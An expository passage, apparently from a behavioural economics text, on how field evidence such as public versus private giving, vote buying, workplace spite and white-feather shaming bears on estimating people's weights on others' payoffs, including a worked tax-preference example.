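People may also act generously because others are watching. Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy studied 183 local labour markets in rural India and found that almost nobody would take a job below the usual wage when other workers could see their choice, but many more would when it was secret. Refusing such a job keeps wages up for everyone, so it looks like a positive weight on other workers' incomes, but many of the refusals came from fear of punishment. Those who punish may still care about the group, or about their own wages.

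In a public-goods experiment by Rege and Telle, people contributed 34% of their money when their contributions were private, and 68% when they had to count the money in front of the group and write the amount on a blackboard. An estimate based only on the public contributions would have greatly overstated the weight people gave to others' costs.

Some apparent matches between laboratory and field behaviour rest on correlation alone. Barr and Serneels had employees of 20 manufacturing firms in Ghana play a trust game, and found that firms with more workers who returned money generously had higher output per worker. These workers may make firms more productive, but productive firms may also attract them or treat their staff in ways that encourage trust.

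### Taxes and votes

Fehr and Charness list the politics of redistribution among the areas where evidence from the laboratory and the field converges. It is also an area where self-interest can easily look like concern for others. Suppose the government taxes all income at one rate and shares the revenue equally, and that collecting the tax wastes half the square of the rate for each dollar of income. A person with income y then prefers the rate

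1 − (y − a × A − b × B)/(average income),

where A and B are the average amounts by which others are ahead of and behind this person. If the formula gives a negative number, the person prefers no tax.

Suppose a third of the people earn $40,000, a third $80,000 and a third $120,000. The table compares selfish people with people who have the average a and b from the earlier meta-analysis.

| Income | Preferred tax rate if selfish | Preferred tax rate with a = 0.467, b = 0.331 |
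|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 50% | 73% |
| $80,000 | 0% | 13% |
| $120,000 | 0% | 0% |

Low earners favour a tax either way, so their votes are weak evidence of their weights. A middle earner's vote for a modest tax is better evidence. High earners would support a tax only if their b were above 1. A single vote also rarely decides an election, so people can vote generously at almost no expected cost.

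Voters may also repay favours. Politicians in Paraguay buy votes through respected villagers, although the ballot is secret and a selfish voter could take the money and vote for someone else. Finan and Schechter used an experiment to measure how strongly villagers repaid trust. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be offered money or aid for their vote. This is a correlation, but it held after Finan and Schechter controlled for people's other social preferences and their connections in the village.

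### Spite and group loyalty

Most field evidence of people harming others involves people with a grievance. When a US sales call centre changed its targets so that the same performance earned 13% less, many staff deliberately sold customers unsuitable items, which increased refunds. This cost the company money and reduced the staff's own commission. The staff seem to have put a negative weight on the company's payoff, but they may have felt differently before the change, and they may have hoped to have it reversed. People who harm others without provocation seem to be fairly rare, and in the Swiss samples they were too few and too different from each other to form a group of their own.

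The wage experiments varied what colleagues earned, not which group they belonged to, so they don't measure in-group and out-group weights. The earlier studies of army platoons and villages compared real groups, but only in experimental games.

Outside such games, loyalty to a group is hard to separate from social pressure. In Britain in 1914, before conscription, young women began handing white feathers, a sign of cowardice, to men who had not joined the army. Becker used local newspapers to trace how the practice spread, and found that volunteering rose by a third in the ten days after the first report of it. Some of the men who enlisted were avoiding shame, so the great risk they took for their country is not clear evidence of a very high in-group weight.
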